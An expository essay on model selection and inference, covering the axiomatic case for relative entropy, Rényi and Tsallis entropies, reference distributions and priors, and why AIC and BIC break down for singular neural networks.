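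Some methods partly get around Yang's result. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes using the data to judge whether a finite model is adequate, then choosing BIC if it is and AIC if it isn't. Grünwald and Roos describe another method, the switch distribution, which Tim van Erven and colleagues introduced in 2007. For our coin, it would predict the first flips with the fair coin and then switch to the fitted one, averaging over all possible switch times, which requires a prior over those times. The fitted coin's poor early predictions no longer count against it, so the method can detect smaller biases than BIC does. It is still consistent, and its predictions fall short of the best rate by a factor of order ln ln n, compared with ln n for BIC. For a million flips, those two quantities are 2.6 and 13.8.

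## Do the axioms force relative entropy, and do they apply to trained models?

Evidence and code length both depend on a weighting that the data do not supply. Supporters of the axiomatic view accept a prior from the start, but claim that every alternative to relative entropy leads to inconsistent results. However, critics have found other rules that satisfy the axioms under one interpretation. Another weakness is that the axioms describe a person changing their beliefs, which is not quite what engineers do when they pick the best of several trained networks.

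### Two readings of system independence

In 1983, within three years of publishing their argument, Shore and Johnson corrected it by adding an axiom for the discrete case. Coordinate invariance is a much weaker constraint there, because a change of coordinates can only reorder a finite list of outcomes.

Karbelkar in 1986 and Uffink in 1995 raised a more serious objection about system independence, the axiom that produces the logarithm. According to *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (Dobáš, Garlaschelli and Jizba, 2026), the objection is that Shore and Johnson assumed, without saying so, that having separate information about two systems means the systems are independent, which does not follow.

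Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, distinguish a strong and a weak reading of the axiom. The strong reading requires that whenever the information about two systems is separate, their joint distribution is the product of the distributions inferred for each system. The weak reading applies only to systems known to be independent, and requires that treating them together or separately gives the same answers.

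The weak reading lets in a whole family of entropies. For any positive number a other than 1, the Rényi entropy of order a is

ln(Σ pᵢᵃ) / (1 − a),

and as a approaches 1 it becomes Shannon's entropy. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, reviews this and several related entropies. Many of them, including the one that the physicist Constantino Tsallis made popular, are increasing functions of the Rényi entropy of the same order, so they have the same maximum.

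To see why the family passes, take order 2. Maximising the entropy then means minimising the sum of the squared probabilities. If two dice are independent, with distributions p and r, the sum for the pair is

Σᵢⱼ (pᵢrⱼ)² = (Σᵢ pᵢ²)(Σⱼ rⱼ²).

Both factors are positive, so when the dice have separate constraints, we minimize the product by minimizing each factor, as we would for each die alone. The same factoring works for any order, but the resulting distribution depends on the order. For a die that averages 4.5, order 2 gives a probability of 0.024 to a 1 and 0.310 to a 6, compared with 0.054 and 0.347 for Jaynes's distribution.

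In the next case, we don't know whether the systems are independent. Two coins each land heads 70% of the time, and the table shows the joint distribution with the highest entropy for each of several orders.

| Order | Two heads | Each mixed outcome | Two tails | Chance of a second head after a head | After a tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.514 | 0.186 | 0.114 | 73% | 62% |
| 1/2 | 0.504 | 0.196 | 0.104 | 72% | 65% |
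| 1 (Shannon) | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 64% | 83% |

Only order 1 gives a product, so the strong reading excludes every other row. The weak reading doesn't apply to coins that might be linked, so it excludes none of those rows.

In the row for orders near 0, the limiting rule maximises the sum of the log-probabilities, which Korbel lists as the Burg entropy. With a uniform prior, this is the same as minimising D(prior || new), the reverse of D(new || prior). Shore and Johnson noted that system independence excludes the reverse direction. That is correct on the strong reading, but the weak reading allows both directions, so the dispute over uniqueness is also about which direction to use.

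### Can one order serve every system?

Caticha and Adom Giffin replied in 2006 that even under the weak reading, people cannot choose a separate order for each system. Suppose order 2 were right for one die and order 1/2 for another. Someone who knows that the dice are independent can also treat them as a single system, which needs a single order. Whatever that order is, the calculation splits into two calculations of the same order, one for each die, and at least one die gets a different answer from before. All systems that anyone might combine must therefore share one order. Caticha and Giffin found its value by looking at large numbers of independent systems, where ordinary probability theory already gives the answer.

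Korbel shows that the number of sequences of n die throws with given frequencies is roughly exp(nH), where H is the Shannon entropy of those frequencies. Jaynes's distribution has an entropy of 1.614 nats and the order-2 distribution 1.595. Over a thousand throws, tens of millions of times as many sequences therefore have Jaynes's frequencies as have the order-2 frequencies. If every sequence was equally likely before we learned that the average was 4.5, the chance that any particular throw was a 1 is now about 0.054, not the 0.024 that the order-2 distribution gives.

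The count assumes that the throws were independent to begin with. Korbel argues that strong interactions or a dependence on history can change the number of configurations, and that the same kind of counting then gives different entropies. He concludes that the structure of the system should guide the choice of entropy. But Caticha and Giffin's argument implies that someone who follows this advice can't also keep the weak reading for every pair of systems. Tsallis accepted something like this in 2015, when he argued that Shore and Johnson's axioms are inadequate for wide classes of complex systems.

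Tsallis was answering Steve Pressé and colleagues, who had argued in 2013 that entropies like his introduce biases that the data do not warrant. The link that order 2 creates between the two coins is one such bias. Pressé and colleagues defended their position later in 2015. Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel sided with Uffink in 2019, deriving the one-parameter family from a corrected reading of the axioms.

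Ferro and colleagues want to tell practitioners when to leave Shannon's entropy behind. They show that the strong reading implies a particular pattern of growth. If W(N) is the effective number of configurations of a system of size N, and separate parts always factorise, then

W(N + M) = W(N) × W(M),

which makes W grow exponentially with size. Many complex systems grow faster or slower than this, and for those they recommend one of the other orders. They also point out, correctly, that having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none.

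Dobáš and colleagues apply the idea to random networks. Maximising Shannon's entropy while fixing only the expected number of links makes each possible link present independently with the same probability. Maximising entropies of other orders under the same constraint makes the links dependent, and the networks can jump between sparse and dense states. In related models that also fix how many links each node should have, closed triangles can be common even when links are rare, as in many real networks. Dobáš and colleagues describe this approach as more agnostic than Shannon's.

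It is more agnostic only until someone picks an order, since each order other than 1 imposes a particular link between the coins. Not knowing whether the coins are linked isn't evidence that they are independent, but it doesn't support any particular link either. Someone who suspects a link could measure the correlation and add it as a constraint. The other orders may be useful for modelling networks, where a researcher can fit the order to data, but that is a different justification from consistency.

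Uffink's objection seems strongest against the version of the axioms without a prior. If the coins are independent under the prior, the strong reading implies only that separate information about each coin is no reason to abandon that assumption.

### Learning two facts together or one at a time

Another argument against the rival orders doesn't use system independence. With a prior, the order-2 rule minimises Σ newᵢ²/priorᵢ. Suppose someone starts by treating two coins as fair and independent, then learns that the first lands heads 70% of the time. The rule gives 0.35 to each outcome in which the first coin is heads and 0.15 to each of the others. When they then learn the same about the second coin, the rule gives two heads 0.49. If they learn both facts at once, it gives two heads 0.45, as in the table. The same two facts therefore leave the coins independent when learned one at a time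 but linked when learned together.

Relative entropy gives 0.49 both ways, and no other order does. The reason is an identity. If a distribution p satisfies an expectation constraint, and "updated" is the result of applying that constraint to the prior, then

D(p || updated) = D(p || prior) − D(updated || prior).

The last term is the same for every p, so replacing the prior with the updated distribution leaves the ranking unchanged. For the die that averages 4.5, the six-heavy distribution has a relative entropy of 0.294 nats to uniform and 0.116 nats to Jaynes's distribution. The difference of 0.178 nats is the relative entropy of Jaynes's distribution to uniform, and it is the same for any other distribution with that average.

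The mathematician Imre Csiszár made this property, which he called transitivity, one of his postulates in 1991. Transitivity alone doesn't single out relative entropy, because minimising squared differences is also transitive. It gives two heads a probability of 0.45 whether the facts come together or separately. One set of Csiszár's postulates leads to the f-divergences, which include relative entropy in both directions and the rules of every Rényi order. Another leads to the Bregman divergences, which include squared differences. Relative entropy is the only rule that satisfies both sets.

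Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, try to derive all of this from one idea, that an equivalent description of a problem should have the same answer. Their example is a building where someone has to infer how many people are in each room. News about the first floor should not affect the other floors. If the news concerns only floor totals, the answer for the floors should be the same as if nobody had mentioned rooms, and the way a floor's total divides among its rooms should not depend on how large the total is. These requirements lead to the f-divergences, which have the form

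Σ pᵢ f(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where p is the candidate, q is the reference distribution and f is a strictly convex function. Relative entropy has f = −log. If news about a floor's total must also leave unchanged whatever people infer from separate news about the ratios between its rooms, only the α-divergences remain. These rank distributions in the same way as the Rényi family.

To get from there to relative entropy, Trésor and colleagues extend the requirement from headcounts to weighted totals. If each room charges a certain rent per person, changing the total rent should not alter the inferred ratios between rooms. Relative entropy doesn't satisfy this requirement. Suppose the reference distribution has 10 people in each of two rooms, with rents of 1 and 2 per person. The usual extension of relative entropy to headcounts gives 10 people in each room when the total rent is 30, but 20 and 40 when it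 is 100. The ratio also changes with the slightly different formula in the paper. Order 2 puts twice as many people in the room with the higher rent whatever the total, so the requirement as worded favours order 2 over relative entropy.

Trésor and colleagues single out relative entropy in their proof by using the identity above, which the other α-divergences don't satisfy. They say that their last axiom implies Csiszár's transitivity, and I think their result is best read as a new way to reach Csiszár's conclusion. It doesn't rely on system independence, so Uffink's objection doesn't apply to it, and someone who accepts transitivity and the f-divergences has a good reason to use relative entropy for updating.

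### When weaker axioms leave a choice

Economists have asked how much of this structure people need to count as reasonable. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) consider a person who learns that the right distribution lies in some set and adopts the one closest to their prior. The paper's basic axioms allow almost any notion of distance, including squared differences.

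They then add an axiom that extends Bayes' rule. Suppose a doctor learns that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. Under the axiom, she should multiply her probabilities of partial and complete recovery by the same factor, since the report doesn't distinguish between them. Under some technical conditions, this leads to the f-divergences. They all produce the same update for reports of this kind and for reports that a probability lies in some interval. They can disagree about other reports, so two people with the same prior and the same public information may reach different conclusions, even though both follow Bayes' rule whenever it applies.

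Dominiak and colleagues add an axiom that singles out one f-divergence. Under this axiom, learning that A is at least some number of times as likely as B should not change the total probability of A and B. They call this divergence the KL divergence, but it is D(prior || new), the reverse of Shore and Johnson's D(new || prior). Suppose A, B and C have prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and someone learns that A is at least as likely as B. Minimising D(prior || new) gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so C keeps its probability. Minimising D(new || prior) gives 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414.

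Many people would probably prefer the first answer, since the news didn't mention C. But the reverse direction fails the two-coin test, because it gives two heads a probability of 0.49 if the facts come separately and 0.514 if they come together. So each direction has an attractive property that the other lacks, and a general requirement of consistency can't settle which property matters more.

### A shortlist is not a convex set

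Shore and Johnson's theorem assumes that the distributions to choose from form a closed convex set. A list of five trained networks is not convex, because a mixture of two of them is usually not on the list. Even the uniqueness axiom can fail for such a list. For example, if the prior is a fair coin and the only candidates are coins with a 0.3 and a 0.7 chance of heads, both are 0.082 nats from the prior. In a convex set, the two could not tie for closest, since a mixture of them would be closer than either.

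Later work partly repairs this. Trésor and colleagues allow finite sets and accept that several distributions may tie, and Dominiak and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule. But the choice of divergence also matters when there are only a few candidates. In an example from Dominiak and colleagues, the prior is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the candidates are (0.3, 0.375, 0.325) and (0.335, 0.405, 0.26). The second is closer to the prior under D(prior || new), at 0.0238 nats against 0.0241, but the first is closer under D(new || prior), at 0.0234 against 0.0249.

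They also work out when such disagreements can't occur. Every f-divergence ranks candidate A at least as close to the prior as candidate B exactly when some noisy process turns B into A and leaves the prior unchanged. The 0.7 coin is a mixture of the 0.99 coin and a fair coin, so all f-divergences agree that it is closer to a fair-coin prior than the 0.99 coin is. There is no reason to expect such a process to exist for two large networks.

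A larger difficulty is that the theorem applies to information that restricts the right distribution to a certain set, and a shortlist of models doesn't provide that. Engineers who train five networks haven't learned that one of the five is right. If they applied the rule anyway, they would choose the network closest to their prior beliefs, and a network that had learned something surprising and true would rank low for that reason.

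### Updating beliefs and choosing a model

The engineers do have data, which the axiomatic method can use through Bayes' rule. Suppose someone finds the coin models with chances of heads of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99 equally plausible, and then sees seven heads and three tails. Their probabilities for the three models become 0.305, 0.695 and 0.0003, and their probability of heads on the next flip becomes 0.639. The axiomatic method ends there, with a mixture that isn't one of the three models.

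If the person has to deploy a single model, they need a measure of how bad each choice would be. Under the log score, which Bernardo's theorem supports, the expected loss from using a model instead of their own beliefs is D(belief || model). This is 0.009 nats for the 0.7 coin and 0.039 nats for the fair coin, so the 0.7 coin is the better choice. Someone who only needs to predict heads or tails would lose nothing by choosing the 0.99 coin instead, since the 0.7 and 0.99 coins both predict heads.

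This also explains why the arguments are in a different order. In updating, the candidate distribution comes first, as in D(new || prior), and the average is weighted by its probabilities. In choosing a model, the candidate comes second, as in D(belief || model) or D(truth || model), because the model only assigns a probability to each outcome and doesn't affect how often it occurs. A theorem that supports the first calculation doesn't automatically support the second, even though both use relative entropy.

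The two orders of relative entropy select the same distribution in one important case. Suppose we fit a model that gives face i probability xⁱ/Z to many throws of a die that average 4.5. Maximum likelihood gives x = 1.449, which produces Jaynes's distribution again. This distribution minimises D(new || uniform) among distributions with an average of 4.5, and it minimises D(observed || model) among models of the form xⁱ/Z. The two orders agree because the model has a fixed feature, the number of spots, and fitting the model amounts to matching that feature's average. A neural network learns its features during training, so no constraint we could write down beforehand picks out the trained network in this way.

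### Turning data into constraints

In 1996 Uffink raised a problem that arises before any of the axioms apply. The method requires constraints on probabilities, so it needs a rule for deriving them from observations. The usual rule sets the expected value of a quantity equal to its sample average. Uffink found Jaynes's argument for this rule unsatisfactory and showed that other rules lead to very different probabilities.

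Suppose ten throws of a die come up 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, which average 4.5. If we start from a uniform prior and constrain only the mean, the probability of a 1 is 0.054. If we constrain the frequency of every face, it is 0, because no 1 came up. If we are more cautious and require only a mean of at least 4, it is 0.103. All three answers minimise relative entropy under their respective constraints. A language model allows far more choices, since we could constrain the frequencies of words, pairs of words or whole documents. Constraining the frequencies of whole documents would reproduce the training set.

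Dominiak and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a suitable linear constraint can reproduce any Bayesian update. But constructing that constraint requires knowing how probable the message was under each state of the world, and anyone who knows those probabilities can use Bayes' rule directly.

The closest current match to Shore and Johnson's problem is probably reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reference policy serves as the prior, and the policies whose average reward reaches a given level form a convex set. The induced policy is the member of that set with the smallest relative entropy to the reference policy. It multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), up to normalization, just as the die's recipe multiplies each face's probability by a power of x. Even here, the constraint is a target that engineers set, not a fact they learned. They could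 use the theorem to decide how to change the policy for a given reward model, but each reward model defines its own constraint, and the axioms provide no way to compare these constraints.

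## Can the reference distribution be removed?

The axioms for updating do not specify the starting prior. Tseng hoped to do without one, and Shore and Johnson's derivation for a finite list of outcomes seems to show that this is possible. Whether the prior can be removed depends on whether the outcomes form a list or a continuum.

### Continuous outcomes

Suppose a score depends only on the model's own density p(x), and adds up some function of it over all the outcomes:

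S(p) = ∫ F(p(x)) dx.

Entropy has this form, with F(p) = −p log p. We set F(0) = 0 so that adding impossible outcomes does not change the score. If the score measures a property of the model, it should not depend on the scale we use to describe the outcomes.

Take a model that makes every length between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its density is 1 over a width of 1, so its score is F(1). Now change the unit of length so that the same range has a width of 1/h. The density becomes h and the score becomes F(h)/h. If the score is to stay the same, then

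F(h) = h F(1)

for every positive h, which makes F linear. The score of any model is then F(1) × ∫ p(x) dx, and since every density integrates to one, all models tie.

A ranking needs only the order of the models' entropies, but some changes of scale alter even that. Switching from metres to centimetres adds ln 100 to every model's entropy, so the order stays the same. A scale that stretches some regions more than others can change the order, as happened with the sides and areas of squares. We can construct such a scale from any model A by labelling each outcome with the probability that A gives to everything below it. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 1, A is uniform (provided its density was positive everywhere), and the uniform density has the highest entropy of any density on that interval. A rule that prefers low entropy therefore ranks A last. If we construct the scale from model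 B instead, B comes last. The same argument works for every strictly concave F, and for every strictly convex F with the order reversed, so it also covers the Rényi entropies.

A second density m(x) solves the problem, as it did for the squares. Caticha (2008) concludes in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* that, strictly speaking, continuous outcomes have no Shannon entropy, only relative entropy with respect to a density that people have agreed to call uniform.

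### Lists of outcomes

A finite list of outcomes has no coordinates to rescale, and entropy gives a score without a prior. But entropy is permutation invariant, so it treats the listed outcomes as equals, and the distribution that maximises it depends on how we list them. Suppose a ball is red, blue or green and we know nothing else about it. Maximum entropy gives red a probability of 1/2 if we list the outcomes as "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if we list all three colours.

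The ranking of finished models also depends on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose model A gives red a probability of 1/2, model B gives it 1/3, and both divide the rest equally between blue and green. If the list has only red and not red, A has an entropy of 0.693 nats and B has 0.637, so B ranks higher under Tseng's rule. If the list has red, blue and green, A has 1.040 nats and B has 1.099, so A ranks higher.

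Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give a subtler case. We learn that half of all birds fly, and want the probability that some animal is a bird. If we describe animals by whether they are birds and whether they fly, maximum entropy gives 1/2. If we describe them by whether they are birds and whether they are flying birds, it gives 2/3, because the second description doesn't separate non-birds that fly from those that don't, and so has three possibilities instead of four. Both descriptions seem adequate to express what we were told.

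Halpern and Koller prove that if a method ignores irrelevant information and its conclusions never depend on how the problem is described, it can do essentially nothing except draw logical consequences. For the ball, it could conclude only that the probability of red is between 0 and 1. Such a method can't even assume by default that two unrelated propositions are independent.

Trésor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the other direction. Suppose we learn only the number of people on one floor of their building. Any method that then estimates the number in each room has to divide that total among the rooms, and under their axioms the rule for dividing it is a reference distribution. If we also require that renaming the rooms doesn't change the estimates, the reference has to be uniform over rooms. Without that requirement, the reference can be any distribution, but the method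 still needs one. Splitting one room in two with a partition wall would change the uniform estimates, even though nobody had moved.

### Jaynes's invariant measure

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, thought that maximum entropy might be the final answer for discrete priors, but he saw that continuous ones needed a further principle. His remedy was to treat a continuum as the limit of a list. Spread N points over the range so that a fraction m(x) dx of them falls in a small interval around x. A point near x then has a probability of about p(x)/(N m(x)), and the entropy of the list is approximately

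ln N − ∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / m(x) ) dx.

The first term grows without bound, but it is the same for every model, so we can drop it. The remaining term is minus the relative entropy of p to m. Jaynes called m the invariant measure. The limit determines the form of the score but not m, which, as Caticha points out, depends on which intervals we decided to call equal when we placed the points.

Jaynes wanted to find m from symmetry, using the principle that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Suppose two people are looking for a particle on a long line and measure its position from different origins. If neither knows anything that distinguishes one origin from the other, they have the same information, so both must use the same function m. Then m(x) = m(x + a) for every shift a, so m is constant. For an unknown duration, the two people may instead use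 different units, which requires m(t) = c m(ct) for every factor c. m(t) is then proportional to 1/t, which gives the range from 1 to 10 seconds the same weight as the range from 10 to 100.

Both of these measures are improper, but this does not affect the ranking of a fixed list of models, because multiplying m by a constant shifts every model's score by the same amount.

The approach works best in physics. Caticha lists three cases: equal volumes of ordinary space, equal volumes of a curved space whose distances we know, and equal volumes of positions and momenta, which the motion of classical particles preserves. Elsewhere the available symmetries are often too weak to determine a single density. For a coin, swapping the names of heads and tails requires only that m(θ) = m(1 − θ), which infinitely many densities satisfy. Jaynes obtained a single answer, 1/(θ(1 − θ)), by requiring in effect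 that multiplying the odds of heads by any constant should make no difference. Someone who knows that most real coins are close to fair has no reason to accept that requirement.

Even a measure well grounded in physics can be wrong. By 1900, predictions based on volume in the space of positions and momenta gave the wrong heat capacities, and real systems always had less entropy than predicted. Jaynes describes this as the first clue to quantum theory, in which an atom's energy can take only certain values. He counts it as a success for maximum entropy because the failure revealed a missing constraint. That is fair, but physicists discovered the error by experiment, and symmetry arguments had not revealed it.

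### Reference priors

In 1979, José Bernardo proposed a different method, which selects the prior over parameters that maximizes the information we expect to gain from the data. For each possible prior w, we calculate the relative entropy of the posterior (the updated distribution over parameters) to the prior, average it over the data the model predicts, and choose the w with the highest average.

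For a single coin flip, this gives an absurd answer. The best prior puts half its probability on a two-headed coin and half on a two-tailed one, because one flip then settles the matter completely. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment without limit. After n flips the posterior is close to a bell curve with variance 1/(n I(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, and the average relative entropy is approximately

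½ ln(n / 2πe) + ∫ w(θ) ln( √I(θ) / w(θ) ) dθ.

Only the integral depends on the prior, and it is largest when w is proportional to √I(θ), which is Jeffreys' prior again. This prior represents the same beliefs on every scale, because √I(θ) changes with the scale exactly as a density does. But other priors are invariant too. *On obtaining invariant prior distributions* generalises the link between Jeffreys' prior and relative entropy and obtains a wide class of invariant priors that includes Jeffreys'.

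Reference priors also presuppose a model, including the plan of the experiment. If we decide in advance to flip a coin ten times, the reference prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If we decide to flip until we get seven heads, it is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Suppose either plan produces the same seven heads and three tails, ending in a head. The probability of heads on the next flip is 0.682 under the first plan and 0.667 under the second. A uniform prior gives 0.667 under both plans, and Jaynes's measure gives 0.700.

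With several parameters, someone also has to put them in order of interest. For a bell curve, a person interested mainly in the mean gets a prior that treats all means alike for a given spread, while a person interested in the mean divided by the spread gets one that favours means near zero. Two people can analyse the same data with the same model and start from different "uninformative" priors because they asked different questions. That is probably tolerable if each wants to answer only their own question, but it is awkward if they want a common ranking.

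### Is a reference a defect?

Caticha thinks the reference distribution cannot be removed, because every entropy has one, stated or not. He admits that choosing one can be tricky. Symmetry sometimes helps, but apart from Bayes' rule and his own method, he knows of no fixed rules for turning information into a prior. When his method gives a bad answer, he blames the variables, the prior or the constraints. This protects relative entropy from any counterexample, but only by leaving all the risk with whoever chose the prior.

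The objective Bayesians Jon Williamson and Jürgen Landes hold that degrees of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence, and should otherwise be spread evenly over the basic possibilities that a person can express. In 2013 they derived all three requirements from the aim of minimizing worst-case expected loss.

In the die example, the logarithm of each probability in Jaynes's distribution for a mean of 4.5 is a constant plus a multiple of the number of spots. The distribution's expected log loss is therefore 1.614 nats under every true distribution with that mean. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if Jaynes's distribution is the true one, so no forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss over the distributions with that mean.

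This argument uses no prior, but its result depends on how the possible outcomes are listed. For the ball of unknown colour, the safest forecast gives red 1/2 if the forecaster has to predict "red" or "not red", and 1/3 if they have to predict which of the three colours it is. Williamson accepts that the result depends on language and argues that a person's language is evidence, since people tend to develop words for distinctions that matter. Halpern and Koller likewise suggest that the choice of language carries a great deal of information. That seems right for the vocabulary of a mature science, but much less so for a newly drawn-up list of categories.

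Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a more technical objection in 1971. Suppose someone gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, so their probability of rolling a 1 or a 6 is 1/3. They expect to learn the die's true mean and then update by maximum entropy. If the mean is 4.5, their probability of a 1 or a 6 becomes 0.402, and it rises above 1/3 for every mean except 3.5. But a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after learning the mean. That is possible here only if they are already certain that the mean is 3.5, which hardly anyone who is unsure how a die is loaded would be.

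Jaynes replied that the mean is a property of a distribution, not an event that could have a probability beforehand. However, people can be unsure how a die is loaded, and a prior over its face probabilities represents that uncertainty. Suppose all combinations of face probabilities for a three-sided die are equally plausible. If we then learn that the mean is 2.5, the probability of rolling a 1 is 0.125 under Bayes' rule and 0.116 under maximum entropy. Only Bayes' rule is consistent with a starting probability of 1/3 for each face.

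Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that stating a prior openly doesn't remove the objection. Suppose we learn a new ratio between the probabilities of A and B. Minimising D(new || prior) multiplies the odds of a third outcome, C, by exp(d), where d is the relative entropy of the new split between A and B to the old one. Since d is positive whenever the ratio changes, C always becomes more likely. In the earlier example, its probability rose from 0.4 to 0.414. Someone who knows that such news is coming can predict this increase, so they should already have made it. Seidenfeld also showed that maximum entropy depends on the choice of possibilities even when every constraint holds under each choice.

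These objections weaken the case for updating on constraints more than the case for using a reference for ranking. But they also undermine the idea that a uniform distribution expresses ignorance neutrally, so anyone who uses one as a reference needs another reason for choosing it.

### References for a list of trained models

A uniform reference distribution is hard to justify for language models. It gives a common word and a rare fragment the same probability, although anyone who reads English knows that the common word is more likely. It also depends on how engineers divide the text. Suppose a tokeniser with a vocabulary of 50,000 splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens. The passage has a log-probability of −2,705 nats if all tokens are equally likely, but −5,545 nats if all 256 byte values are equally likely. Normalised maximum likelihood and universal machines avoid the choice between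 tokens and bytes, but they require a choice of model class or machine instead.

Equal weights on the candidates themselves have a similar problem. Suppose four of five networks share a design and differ only in their random seeds. Equal weights give that design a prior probability of 80%, and training more copies would raise it further. To compare the two designs, it makes more sense to divide the weight between them first and then among the copies of each.

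Reference priors are not much help either, because the candidates have finished training and their parameters are no longer uncertain. Jeffreys' formula also gives no usable prior if some combination of a network's parameters can always change without affecting its output, because the determinant of the Fisher information is then zero everywhere.

A reference policy is easier to defend, because it is a real model that someone chose for a purpose. If engineers believe that their original language model has useful behaviors that the reward doesn't measure, they have a reason to prefer, among candidates with equal reward, the one with the smallest relative entropy to the original. This reason is only as good as that belief. It also doesn't extend to candidates with different rewards, because ranking those by relative entropy would put the original model, which scores zero, ahead of every improvement.

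For judging predictions, the most defensible reference is the distribution of the texts that the model will have to predict. The proof about continuous outcomes does not apply to ranking by log loss on a sample of those texts, because the score depends on the data as well as the model. A change of scale multiplies every candidate's density at an observed outcome by the same factor, which cancels when we subtract one log loss from another. The comparison does not use a uniform distribution. If the engineers disagree about the right mixture of prose and code, they can check what their users write.

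## Why the standard criteria break down in neural networks

Engineers need to correct for fitting when they have no data to spare for testing, or when they want to know how much of a good fit comes from the network's flexibility. AIC and BIC provide this correction for simple models, but neural networks usually violate all four assumptions used to derive these criteria: one parameter setting is better than all others, the Fisher information matrix is invertible there, observations far outnumber parameters, and training finds the setting with the highest likelihood.

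### Symmetries and unused units

A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equally good settings. This does little harm to BIC because the settings are separate points, and together they change the log evidence by an amount that does not grow with the sample size.

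Rescaling the weights causes a worse problem. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero when the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself when it is positive. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The best settings therefore form a continuous curve along which the likelihood is flat, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. BIC's derivation divides by the square root of a determinant that is zero here, and Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Laplace approximation used in that derivation is not appropriate for neural networks.

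No fixed parameter count works for neural networks, because the number of parameters that stop mattering depends on the true distribution. If rescaling were the only problem, we could subtract one parameter for each hidden unit. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves something like this for networks whose activation function is a power, such as a square. When symmetries are the only source of redundancy, the evidence penalty is ½ log n for each remaining parameter. But when a network has an unnecessary unit, that unit's outgoing weight can be zero, and its incoming weights can then take any value.

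Unused units also make AIC unreliable. Suppose a useless unit has two parameters, one of which lets it take any of 20 unrelated shapes, and training picks the shape that best fits the noise. Adding the unit then raises the log-likelihood by more than 2 nats in 61% of samples, compared with 14% for adding two useless parameters to a regular model. AIC's penalty for two parameters is 2 nats, so it selects the model with the useless unit in most samples.

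The shortage of data can make both criteria produce absurd rankings. Suppose a network with a million parameters is trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Its BIC penalty is ½ × 1,000,000 × ln 60,000, or about 5.5 million nats. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a total log loss of only 60,000 × ln 10, or about 138,000 nats. BIC therefore ranks blind guessing above the network, even if the network labels every image correctly with complete confidence. AIC's penalty of a million nats produces the same ranking.

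Training rarely reaches the maximum likelihood. Engineers stop training early, penalise large weights and compute each step from a small random batch of data. Reaching the maximum might not help, since a large network can often fit its training data perfectly, including the noise.

### The smallest example

The model y = abx + noise is about the simplest network with a hidden unit. Let the inputs have an average square of 1, let the noise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let a and b lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the true output is zero, so that y is pure noise. The relative entropy of the truth to the model is then

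K(a, b) = ½a²b².

This relative entropy is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross. The Fisher matrix has a² and b² on the diagonal and ab off it, so its determinant is a²b² − (ab)², which is zero everywhere. BIC does not account for this, and its penalty for the two parameters is log n.

To find the right charge, we can compare the network's evidence with that of a model that always outputs zero. Apart from a random factor due to the noise, which does not grow with n, the ratio is

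∫∫ exp(−nK(a, b)) w(a, b) da db,

where w is the prior over the parameters. The size of this integral depends on how much prior probability lies where K is close to zero. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models of this kind, extracts that information from the integral of Kᶻ, treated as a function of z. With a uniform prior,

∫∫ Kᶻ w da db = 2⁻ᶻ × ∫₀¹ a²ᶻ da × ∫₀¹ b²ᶻ db = 2⁻ᶻ / (2z + 1)².

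The result becomes infinite at z = −½, which mathematicians call a pole. The pole has order 2 because the factor 2z + 1 is squared. In general, if the pole nearest zero is at −λ and has order m, the prior probability that K is smaller than some tiny ε is roughly proportional to

ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

With n observations we can't distinguish K from zero when it is much smaller than 1/n, so the evidence shrinks like n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives a charge of

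λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

Here λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. For the network, λ = ½ and m = 2, so the penalty is ½ log n − log log n.

The network loses less than the regular model y = cx + noise when there is no effect, because its prior puts more probability on weak effects. If c, like a and b, can be anything from −1 to 1, the two models describe exactly the same functions. But a uniform prior on c gives a 10% probability that the slope is within 0.1 of zero, while uniform priors on a and b give a 33% probability, because the product ab is often small.

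Suppose the prior is proportional to |ab|, so it is zero on the cross. The integral becomes 2⁻ᶻ / (z + 1)², with a pole of order 2 at −1. The learning coefficient rises from ½ to 1, and the penalty is log n − log log n. The table gives the penalties in nats, including the constant terms but not the effect of noise in the sample.

| Observations | BIC for the network | Network, uniform prior | Network, prior proportional to the size of ab | y = cx, uniform prior |
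|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.00 | 2.41 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 2.72 | 6.31 | 4.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 4.66 | 10.51 | 6.68 |

With a uniform prior, the model with two parameters has a lower complexity penalty than the model with one. The choice of prior also matters more as data accumulate, changing the network's evidence by a factor of 4 with 100 observations and about 345 with a million. In a regular model, the prior's effect on the log evidence normally stops growing.

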